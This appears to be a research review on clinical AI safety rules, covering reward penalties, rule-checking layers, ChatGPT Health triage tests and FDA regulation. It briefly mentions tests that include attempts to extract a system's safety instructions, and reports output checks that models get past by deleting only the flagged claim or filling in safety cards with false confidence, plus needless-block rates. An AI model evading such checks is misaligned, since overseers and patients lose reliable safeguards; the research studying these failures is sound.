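An unsafe treatment cancels the full reward for clinical quality, while under-triage cancels only half of it. To avoid penalising related failures twice, only the largest penalty in each group counts, so under-triage adds no further penalty once the model has missed a warning sign. The study did not vary the penalties, so it does not show whether heavier ones would have prevented more failures.

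Those failures included under-triaging 33 patients, 12.9% of the 256 cases. Some cases tested other problems, such as attempts to extract the system's safety instructions, so the violation rate among patients in a real crisis was probably higher. Schmidgall and colleagues found that in many failures the model never asked the question that would have revealed the danger.

The grader in this test belonged to the same model family as the one that gave the rewards in training, so it may have missed the same errors. In a separate study, psychiatrists played the patients in 60 matched pairs of consultations, and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. The graders scored the trained model higher than the original in 76.7% of pairs. The trained model avoided inappropriate treatments in 88.3% of consultations, compared with 80.0% for the original, but that difference could be due to chance. The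 human grading therefore gives stronger evidence of better interviewing than of better safety.

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) involved clinicians more directly in training *SafeMed-R1*. They had 160 doctors review AI-written medical answers and reasoning, and kept 311,088 items for training. They also trained the model on safety and ethics and exposed it to deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers. In adversarial tests, unsafe outputs fell by only about 3% to 5% compared with the original model. Accuracy on medical exams rose from 77.7% to 79.6%, so the safety training didn't reduce medical knowledge.

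### Scoring answers against a map of the body

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, replaced human preferences with a score calculated from a network of 847,392 drugs, diseases, body functions and other medical concepts:

$$s = S_{\text{hom}} \times \sigma(S_{\text{path}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{int}})$$

$S_{\text{hom}}$ measures whether an answer respects safe limits for values such as blood potassium. $S_{\text{path}}$ measures whether its medical connections are plausible, and $\sigma$ converts that to a number between 0 and 1. $P_{\text{int}}$ is the severity of the worst interaction between the drugs the answer mentions. Because the parts are multiplied, a severe interaction pulls the whole score towards zero. When the parts were averaged instead, high scores on the others could offset a dangerous drug combination,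 and the share of answers that passed the safety test fell from 90.8% to 86.2%.

The model wrote eight answers to each of 1,750 invented scenarios. The researchers used the score to pick a better and a worse answer from each set, then trained the model to prefer the better one. They repeated this five times with fresh answers, then ran a separate rule checker on answers to 500 new invented scenarios. The checker raised no alert on 86.4% of the finished model's answers, compared with 65.2% for the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 ordinary human preferences. Training directly on the 1,750 scenarios without the scoring reached only 67.3%, so seeing similar cases explains little of the gain.

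The rule checker shares no trained parts with the score, but both draw on DrugBank, the drug interaction database, and could share its gaps. Doctors' ratings are a better check. Doctors found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the new model's answers and 14.1% of the comparison model's, based on about 100 answers each. By the researchers' own score, 9.2% of the new model's answers were still unsafe. Abdullah and colleagues have not tested the model on real clinical notes.

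### Do models learn rules that training left out?

If training on some rules made a model obey others, developers would not need to list every rule. To test this cleanly, researchers would have to leave some clinical rules out of training completely and then count how often the model broke them. None of these medical experiments did that, but two came close.

Abdullah and colleagues removed the drug interaction term from their score and retrained the model. They measured its recognition of dangerous drug combinations by F1, which falls with both missed combinations and false alarms. F1 was 91.6 with the term and 79.1 without it, compared with 72.8 for the model trained on human preferences, so about a third of the improvement remained without the term. But removing the term did not fully remove the rule, because the training scenarios and the network used for the rest of the score still included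 drug interactions.

*ProMedical* has a similar result. The untrained Qwen3-8B judged safety correctly in 63% to 66% of cases, and the reward model trained without safety examples did so in 79.20%. These figures suggest an improvement, although *ProMedical* says that without safety examples the reward model fell back to roughly the level of the untrained model. Learning to judge medical quality seems to have improved its judgement of safety too, perhaps because many unsafe answers are also medically wrong.

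The most direct test comes from outside medicine. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a model to recognise harmful requests and answers, but excluded 10% of the safety rules and all their examples from training. On cases covered by the missing rules, the model's average F1 was 0.61. Giving the model the relevant rule with each case raised this to 0.75. Without a score for the untrained model on the same cases, we can't tell how much training on the other rules helped. But the improvement does show that the model had not fully worked out the missing rules from its training.

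Training a risk score to obey one rule may do little to make it obey others. In Kumar's earthquake models, obeying the monotonicity rule did not make them obey the threshold rule. Rare triggers are also a problem when training on many detailed rules. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), a model trained on examples of food and construction safety did worse than an untrained version that followed the written rules step by step. The gap was larger for food safety, which has more rules and finer distinctions. The paper suggests that as rules become more detailed, a training set of fixed size contains fewer examples of each condition.

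### What obedience costs, and when the rule is wrong

The accuracy lost by building in a rule depends mainly on how well the rule fits the data. In the two cancer studies, the loss was too small to detect. Koklev tested three boosting programs on five sets of credit records and found a relative loss of AUC between almost zero and 2.9%. The loss was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. Kumar's earthquake models lost much more accuracy.

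When developers build a safety rule into a model trained on clinicians' labels, part of the measured drop in accuracy may not be a real loss, because the test marks the model wrong when it obeys a rule that the clinician broke. Developers should therefore also measure accuracy against labels that experts have checked.

A wrong rule is a more serious danger because a constraint makes the model follow it for every patient. For example, a developer might require that predicted risk never fall as body temperature rises. That is right for fever but wrong for patients who are dangerously cold. The table shows the effect on 1,000 invented patients.

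| Temperature | Patients | Deaths | Risk without the constraint | Risk with the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 20 | 4 | 20% | 5.3% |
| Normal | 880 | 44 | 5% | 5.3% |
| High | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The constrained model can't give cold patients a higher risk than patients with a normal temperature. Its best fit to the data gives both groups their combined death rate of 48 in 900. The cold patients' predicted risk drops by almost three-quarters, but there are so few of them that overall accuracy barely changes. The developer could avoid this by replacing temperature with two inputs, degrees above normal and degrees below it, and requiring risk to rise with each.

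Accuracy does fall when a rule is wrong for most patients. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine of their constraints, the model did significantly worse at every training size. But a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a rule is wrong. In the bladder cancer records, the pattern contradicted the rule, probably because of treatment. Someone has to find out why the data and the rule disagree before choosing between them.

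Rules also change, and they are hard to update once trained into a model. When new drugs or interactions appear, Abdullah and colleagues have to retrain their scoring network and then repeat the language model's training from the start. Until they do, a dangerous new combination may score as safe. Gaps in the medical network were already the largest source of the model's remaining errors, and two-thirds of those errors were in cancer care, where treatments change within months.

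## Experiments that check each output before it is used

An output check is a separate program that tests each of a model's outputs against a set of rules before anyone acts on it. The check does not alter the model, so a developer can change a rule without retraining. In experiments, such checks stopped nearly all violations of the rules they contained. They stopped far fewer of the errors that radiologists had defined separately from those rules, because an answer can obey every coded rule and still be wrong.

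### How a check works

Take a triage model and the rule that an adult with a systolic pressure of 90 or below must not get level 4 or 5. The check has three steps:

1. **Extract the facts.** The program reads the patient's age and blood pressure from the record, and the level from the model's output.
2. **Match the rules.** It tests whether the patient meets the trigger and, if so, whether the level breaks the rule.
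3. **Act.** It allows the output, repairs it, blocks it or passes the case to a clinician.

A repair can change the output directly or have the model try again. If the model assigns level 4 to a patient with a pressure of 84, the simplest repair is to change the level to 3. That satisfies the rule, but the patient may need level 2.

For a model like KATE, both facts are numbers that a program can read directly. As long as the recorded pressure is right, the check will stop every violation of this rule. Extraction is harder when the trigger is buried in a doctor's notes or the output is free text, because another model usually has to read them. Let $v$ be the model's violation rate, and $m$ the share of its violations that the check misses because a fact is wrong or absent. If the check corrects or withholds everything else that breaks the rule, then

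$$\text{violation rate after the check} = v \times m$$

Suppose that 1,000 patients meet the trigger, the model breaks the rule for 100 of them, and the extraction step misses the trigger in 50. If those misses are spread evenly across the patients, about 5 violations go undetected, or 0.5% of the patients. But the same unclear notes may cause errors in both the model and the extraction step. In the worst case, all 50 misses are among the 100 violations, and 5% of the patients have an undetected violation. A developer therefore needs to test extraction on the cases that the model gets wrong, as well as across all patients. Missed triggers were also the main weakness of the rule layer for womb cancer.

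### Five language models behind one check

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, applied the same check to the answers of five language models, which learned mainly from text rather than from clinicians' labels. With each answer, the model must fill in a "safety card" that records details such as the type of advice, the model's confidence and any missing information. The check applies 15 fixed rules to the card and the answer. One rule forbids diagnoses and treatment recommendations in messages to patients. Another requires any advice to seek care to include one of 14 set phrases. Most of the rules concern what the model may say and when, rather than clinical limits such as a blood pressure of 90.

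If the model used the wrong patient's identifier, the check blocks the answer immediately. For most other violations, it sends the model a description of the error and allows two attempts at repair before passing the case to a clinician. Most of the facts it checks come from the card, so a model that is wrong but confident can pass the low-confidence rule.

Wu and colleagues tested each model on 200 invented scenarios and 200 based on hospital records. The table gives the lower and higher result from the two sets for the version of the check with the most detailed repair instructions. The rates are shares of all scenarios, not only those that met a trigger.

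| Model | Violations without the check | With the check and a clinician | With the check, no clinician | Answers allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 65.0–69.5% | 2.0–2.5% | 44.0–49.5% | 51.5–56.0% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5–72.5% | 1.0% | 35.0–36.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 19.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% | 15.5–20.5% | 81.0–84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0–16.0% | 0% | 0.5–3.5% | 95.0–98.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5–14.0% | 0–1.0% | 0.5–1.0% | 99.5% |

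According to the paper's summary, the rate with a clinician is 6% or less for every model, and the highest figure in the paper's tables is 4.0%. But no clinician took part in the "with a clinician" runs. A fixed message, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, replaced each answer the check stopped. In the "without a clinician" runs, the stopped answers went to the user anyway. A real product could refuse to answer instead, so the fourth column mostly shows how well each model can repair its own answers.

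Qwen's violation rates also overstate the danger, because a badly formatted safety card counts as a violation. On the invented scenarios, such cards made up 88 of the 153 violations in its unchecked answers.

Llama 8B's results don't fit Wu and colleagues' argument that a model's success at repair determines how safe it is without a clinician. On the invented scenarios, it repaired 21 of 22 answers, the same as Sonnet 4.5, but its violation rate without a clinician was about 35%. The check had blocked another 69 of its answers with no chance of repair.

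The researchers also ran a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Its violation rate was 24.9% without the check, 2.4% with the check alone, and 0.0% with the check and a clinician. The check allowed 98.0% of the model's answers.

### A zero that the rules themselves measure

Violation rates near zero are almost inevitable when the rules in the check also define what counts as a violation. *CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, although its model is closer to one trained on clinicians' labels. The model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on acupuncture case reports, textbooks and classical texts after GPT-5.2 had reorganised them and filled in missing steps of reasoning. The check forbids certain pairs of acupuncture points, and certain points for certain patients, such as the Hegu point in pregnancy.

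The original Qwen model broke a rule in 30.0% of 1,000 new cases. Training on practitioners' cases lowered the rate to 4.0%, and adding the check lowered it to zero. The drop from training alone suggests that a model can learn many rules from examples. The paper gives no violation rate for the practitioners' cases, so the model may have learned the remaining violations from them or introduced its own. The 4.0% is also a share of all cases, so the rate could be much higher in a subgroup such as pregnant patients.

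The model repaired all 40 violations that the check found. But a repair counted as successful if it removed the forbidden points, even if the new prescription did not suit the patient. The researchers also made sure the rule database covered every medical term in the test cases, so the experiment did not test what happens when the database has gaps.

### Harmful answers that passed every rule

Wu and colleagues asked an emergency physician to review 50 results from the 70B model without knowing the check's verdicts. Of the 30 answers that had passed every rule, the physician rated 5 potentially harmful (16.7%, 95% confidence interval 7.3% to 33.6%), including two at catastrophic severity. All five contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread lab result, a missed acute neurological problem or an unsuitable drug. Even the lower end of the confidence interval is far above the 0.0%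 violation rate for the same model and check, so obeying these rules was a poor sign that an answer was safe.

The size of the problem is uncertain. With 30 answers, changing one rating moves the result by more than three percentage points. Another physician might well have rated some answers differently, given how much the Glasgow consultants disagreed about the same intensive care patients. Nobody rated the model's unchecked answers, so we can't tell from the review how much harm the check prevented. The other 20 results were the fixed messages that replaced stopped answers. The physician rated none of these harmful, but found that all lacked critical information.

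Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, gave six language models simulated radiology paperwork tasks, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. The six, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, were general-purpose models rather than ones trained on clinicians' labels. The study measured errors against a standard separate from the check, set by three radiologists who had agreed in advance what the record should and should not contain for 48 invented cases.

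| Safeguard | Attempts with a serious error |
| --- | --- |
| Basic system checks only | 19.4% |
| 11 fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a second language model as checker | 13.2% |

The drop from the rules alone was 2.8 percentage points and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5). Both safeguards together cut serious errors by about a third.

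The rules could check whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right patient, but not whether it was true. For 43 of the cases, the researchers made a second version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung. With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of attempts at these versions still ended in a serious error. The models had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited it as a source. When this happens, the rules receive a false fact even if the extraction is perfect.

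### When a language model supplies the facts

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a check for mental health chatbots, which are general language models in this study. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled its four rules:

- In a crisis, or when the user self-harms, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers.
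- If the problem is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a drug it names.
- If the conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour.

A solver proved seven properties of these rules, for example that disordered eating alone never triggers the crisis rule. The rules take 16 facts about each conversation as input. A language model supplies 15 of them, and an exact text search supplies the other, the presence of 988 or 911. The proofs guarantee that the check applies the rules consistently to the facts it receives, but they don't guarantee that those facts are true.

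The number of blocked replies can depend heavily on how the language model extracts facts from each conversation. In a revision, the trainees changed some of the rules, and the team reworded the questions that the model answers about each conversation. On 500 borderline health questions from a collection designed to reveal needless refusals, the number of blocked replies then rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%). Most of this increase came from the newly extracted facts, since even the old rules would have blocked 74 replies with them. The reworded questions had led the model to leave more facts undetermined, and the check assumes the most worrying possibility for any undetermined fact.

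After the revision, the check passed 56 of the 500 replies unchanged, added a line recommending professional help to 364, and blocked 80. If it ignored undetermined facts, it would block only 24, but it might miss real crises. If it sent every case with an undetermined fact to a person, staff would have to review 431. The trainees kept the cautious setting after seeing these figures. Lyu and colleagues say the check is not ready for users.

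The alternative is to have the language model apply the rules directly. This raised false crisis alarms on 23 of the 81 replies that the trainees' labels marked as needing no correction, compared with 39 for the check. Both methods missed 2 of 13 real violations. But the direct method also flagged 55 of 65 replies as missing a crisis number when they already contained one. The check can't make that mistake because it finds the number by text search.

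*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the diagnoses in AI-written chest X-ray reports follow from the findings in the same report. It covers three general models and four adapted to medicine. A language model turns the findings into yes-or-no facts, counting anything unmentioned as absent. A solver then checks whether the diagnosis follows logically from those facts and a set of clinical rules. For instance, if one rule is that a blunted angle at the base of the lung means fluid around the lung, a report that describes the blunting must also diagnose the fluid.

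The paper reports that the findings support 95.6% to 99.4% of diagnoses, a measure it calls "soundness". These figures are probably too high. By the paper's definition, soundness should equal the precision in the same table, but precision ranges from 47% to 94%. Counting every report without a diagnosis as fully sound would explain the gap.

Singh and colleagues then deleted the unsupported diagnoses and compared the remaining ones with the labels in two X-ray collections. For every model, precision (the share of reported diagnoses that were correct) rose and recall (the share of true diagnoses that were reported) fell, but the sizes of these changes varied widely. In one collection, MedGemma-27B gained 17.8 percentage points of precision and lost 3.3 points of recall. In the other, Lingshu-7B gained 0.3 points of precision and lost 9.2 points of recall. Singh and colleagues consider the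 loss of recall small and worth accepting, but Lingshu-7B's reports arguably became less safe.

The solver does not check whether the findings are right. If a model misses a collapsed lung and reports normal lungs, its conclusion still follows from its findings. Singh and colleagues leave the findings for a radiologist to verify. They found no errors in the 100 translations from text into facts that they examined, but the true error rate could still be about 3%.

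### Blocked outputs, upkeep and conflicting rules

Most of the entries that the safeguards blocked in the radiology paperwork were correct. Only 71 of the 196 blocks by the fixed rules (36%) stopped a real error, compared with 191 of 595 (32%) with the second language model. Half of the fixed rules' needless blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a case's status that no other rule covered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the fewest serious errors without the rules, and only 4 of the 35 blocks the rules placed on its entries were justified.

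These needless blocks did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks the models completed successfully, since they could revise an entry and try again. But revision also let some errors through. A serious error remained in 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block. In some of these, the model had deleted only the claim that the rule rejected and resubmitted the entry with the misleading content still in it.

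If clinicians have to review the answers a check stops, their workload depends heavily on which model wrote them. Based on figures from Wu and colleagues, 1,000 answers would produce 440 to 485 cases for review with Qwen 7B and 15 to 50 with Sonnet 4.5. Wu and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff start dismissing warnings because they see too many. None of these experiments measured alert fatigue, because none had clinicians work through the alerts during a normal shift.

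Rules also need upkeep. Lyu and colleagues can use a solver to recheck their whole rule set in seconds after each change. But the solver can't test the extraction step, so developers must retest that step separately whenever they reword its questions. A check built around 988 and 911 needs a new list of numbers and a new text search before anyone uses it in another country.

When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 8B on more safety examples, its violation rate without the check rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three sets of tests, mainly because the model stopped filling in the safety card correctly. With the check on, the rate of violations reaching users stayed near zero. A hospital that monitored only that rate would not notice the model getting worse, so it should also track how many answers the check stops.

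Several rules can apply to the same answer. Lyu and colleagues rank their rules, so a reply that both lacks a crisis number and gives a drug dose triggers the response for a missing crisis number. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers exceptions to rules. Its system selects guideline advice before a language model writes its answer and does not check the answer afterwards. An exception that clearly applies cancels the advice. If the evidence about the exception conflicts, the system leaves the matter unresolved, and if there is no evidence either way, the advice stands.

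Ranking doesn't help when every possible answer breaks an important rule. For a patient with a clot in the lung and recent bleeding in the brain, one rule could require a blood thinner and another forbid it, so the check has to pass the case to a clinician.

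## Evidence from products in use and the requirements regulators set

Little evidence has been published on how often medical AI products break safety rules, and most of it comes from researchers testing consumer chatbots on invented patients. In the best-known test, ChatGPT Health failed to send about half of emergencies to the emergency department, although one asthma case accounted for most of the failures. Regulators expect device manufacturers to measure accuracy and control hazards. They generally let manufacturers decide which hazards to control, and do not prescribe clinical rules that a model must satisfy.

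### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes is to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing this advice two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct levels from published guidelines.

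The safety rule here is that an emergency must get the highest level. ChatGPT Health broke this rule in 33 of the 64 responses where it applied (51.6%). Among all 480 responses with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in only 9.0%, so the overall rate does not show how it did on emergencies.

The study's supplement gives the failures for each emergency.

| Emergency | Too low a level, symptoms only | Too low a level, with test results |
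| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The 51.6% rate covers only the first two rows. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the other four emergencies in a supplementary analysis, and including them lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate for real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers picked, and the 16 versions of each case describe nearly the same patient. A safer summary is that ChatGPT Health handled four of the six emergencies perfectly, ketoacidosis fairly well and asthma very badly.

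Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. It is always an emergency, so the rule to send the patient to the emergency department overrides any reassuring findings. When the case contained only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent every patient to the emergency department. When it also contained blood tests that confirmed the diagnosis, ChatGPT Health told 5 of 16 patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In some of these answers, it named the condition but still broke the rule, pointing to reassuring details such as a normal potassium level.

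Outsiders can't tell whether such violations are inherited or introduced. The researchers' log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how ChatGPT Health was trained, as a comment quoted by Medical Brief points out. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few extreme cases, which is plausible but can't be checked without the data.

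### A crisis banner that came and went

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner that links to the 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner on seven invented patients with suicidal thoughts, each described with and without medical findings. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%).

One of these patients, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger. The responses without the banner still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

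The paper also claims that the banner appeared more reliably for patients who had not identified a method of suicide than for those who had. The supplement's counts barely support this, since the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for patients who had identified a method and 25 of 128 (20%) for patients who had not. The evidence that irrelevant test results affected the banner is much stronger.

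### How much the answer format matters

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health answer with a single letter and told it not to ask questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this format affects the result in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they ran the original 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the results for the four cases from which the 51.6% was calculated.

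| Format of the test | Emergencies given too low a level |
| --- | --- |
| Original prompt, one-letter answer | 17% |
| Case rewritten in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Case rewritten in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |

Every failure among the free answers, which look the most dangerous, was advice to get care the same day. The original scale has no same-day level, so the graders scored these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of free answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further fact was true, which may be good advice if the patient checks that fact.

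In a separate experiment with a differently worded asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 one-letter answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of 25, but each recommended it in all 25 of its free answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A violation rate measured in one format may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in another.

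This makes the 51.6% hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Other models also failed on the original prompts. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the symptom-only cases, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in only 7 and the patient with ketoacidosis in 9. GPT-5.2 sent both patients there every time.

The answer key is also open to question. A doctor reviewed 15 disputed free answers from the full set of cases, and the doctor's own choice of urgency level fell within the key's accepted range for only 6. The researchers chose these answers because they were disputed, so the key is probably much more reliable across all the cases. Still, some apparent violations may reflect disagreement about how urgent the case was.

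*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 answers from each of three newer models to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a triage level in 8% of its 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Across all 150 answers, the rates were 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%, so the average again understated the failure rate on high-risk answers, where errors matter most.

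*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* included nurses for comparison. Nurses matched the doctors' triage level for 53.1% of children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. These are old models, and agreement with doctors does not measure how often a model violates safety rules. But the nurses' score shows why a chatbot's failures should be compared with a human baseline, which the ChatGPT Health test did not have.

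### Why incident reports can't fill the gap

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Manufacturers must report adverse events, and these reports can reveal a serious failure. But they don't show how many patients a safety rule applied to, so nobody can calculate a violation rate from them. They also miss violations that nobody noticed or that caused no harm.

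Many products fall outside this system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop* that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these scores are often unregulated, as are many of the general-purpose chatbots used in primary care. Methods for monitoring even authorised devices are unsettled. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, and Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee them.

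A hospital would have to audit its own records to find a violation rate, as researchers did with the AI Clinician. This should not be hard for a simple threshold rule, since the hospital already stores the measurements and the model's outputs.

### What a product must show before use

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which tools for clinicians are exempt. An exempt tool must work from ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or continuous signals. It must also support the clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation so that nobody relies mainly on the software.

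Urgency can determine whether FDA regulates a tool. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts future heart problems from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it as a device, because a clinician may have no time to check the reasoning. A sepsis alarm is also a device. A triage model like KATE probably would be too, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not defined which decisions are "time critical".

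An alert that warns clinicians about drug interactions can be exempt. So some software that applies explicit safety rules faces less scrutiny than the learned models whose mistakes it could catch.

For software that does count as a device, FDA published draft guidance in January 2025. FDA recommends that manufacturers report measures such as sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and break them down by subgroup, including by disease severity. Manufacturers should also submit a risk management file that covers hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". Normal conditions matter here because a model can break a safety rule while the software is working as designed.

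The FDA refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce unacceptable risks and check that the measures worked. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires risk management for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Manufacturers must test those systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

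| Document | Accuracy | Named hazards | Explicit clinical rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA decision support guidance | Exempt tools should describe their validation results | Not required for exempt tools | Not required |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Yes, including by subgroup | Yes, chosen by the manufacturer | Not prescribed |
| ISO 14971 | Only where it affects a risk | Yes, chosen by the manufacturer | Only if the manufacturer uses a rule to control a hazard |
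| EU AI Act, as adopted | Yes | Yes, identified by the manufacturer | Not prescribed |

A manufacturer could therefore name "patient with low blood pressure rated non-urgent" as a hazard and test for it, but none of these documents requires it to choose that hazard. Both FDA documents are non-binding, and the one on AI devices is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

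The draft is stricter about clinicians' labels. If clinicians supply the reference answers, the manufacturer should report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. This would reveal labels as inconsistent as those of the Glasgow consultants, but not whether all the clinicians broke the same rule, because they would then agree with each other.

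Most authorised AI devices were authorised by showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If nobody tested the older device against a particular safety rule, the comparison gives no reason to think that the new one obeys it. Manufacturers can also agree a plan with the FDA for later changes, which lets them update a model without a new submission. Since retraining can change how often a model breaks a rule, the plan should include retesting the model against each safety rule.

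### Rules for chatbots

The rules for consumer chatbots are less clear. Under FDA's decision support guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but the guidance leaves the details to older policies. Covington criticises it for offering nothing on consumer tools. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, five months after ChatGPT Health's launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, much as medical devices do.

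FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices sets no policy, but the agency is considering a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Scrutiny would increase with the device's independence and the harm a wrong output could cause. A benchmark could include explicit safety rules, but an overall pass mark would have the same flaw as average accuracy.

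Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA may accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would make violation rates in real use far more important than they are now. FDA also questions whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. It received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing views.

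### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Risk management standards require manufacturers to control hazards, but they don't explain how to turn a hazard into a requirement for a learned model. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), the method used in the AI Clinician audit, is designed for that step. It links each hazard to a safety requirement for the whole system, then to a requirement for the model, and finally to evidence that the model meets it. The table traces one hazard through the work of Festor and colleagues.

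| Step | Untreated low blood pressure |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Low blood pressure continues without treatment, which can cause organ failure and death |
| Safety requirement | The system must not recommend leaving a patient with low blood pressure untreated |
| Requirement on the model | If mean arterial pressure is below 55, do not combine no vasopressor with 20 mL of fluid an hour or less |
| Change to training | Subtract 30 points from the reward for each decision of this kind |
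| Evidence | Compare how often the original and retrained programs recommend it |

Anyone who doubts the result can find the step they disagree with. For example, a doctor might agree that the hazard exists but dispute the limit of 55, which an accuracy score alone would not include.

The last step is the weakest because the requirement forbids a recommendation outright, while the evidence shows only that the retrained program made hazardous recommendations less often. To close the gap, Festor and colleagues would have had to state in advance how many violations were acceptable and then show that the program stayed below that number. They present the program as a proof of concept that is not ready for patients, and conclude that such a model must be "explicitly taught" to avoid dangerous decisions.

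### Safety expectations as contracts

Ahmed (2025), in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, wrote requirements as "contracts" that a program checks while the model runs. The idea comes from software engineering, where a contract states what a piece of code may assume and what it must deliver. Ahmed's models predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. This is mostly an outcome label, though doctors' decisions about discharge affect it. The contracts had three parts:

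- **Before a prediction:** the data must be intact and must come from the right point in time.
- **After a prediction:** the output must be a permissible value, and the number of alerts must stay within a set limit.
- **At all times:** the model's stated uncertainty must be accurate, and it must perform fairly across groups of patients.

Ahmed tested simple models on records from MIMIC-IV and from a collection covering several hospitals. Some exceeded the limit on alerts even though they were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

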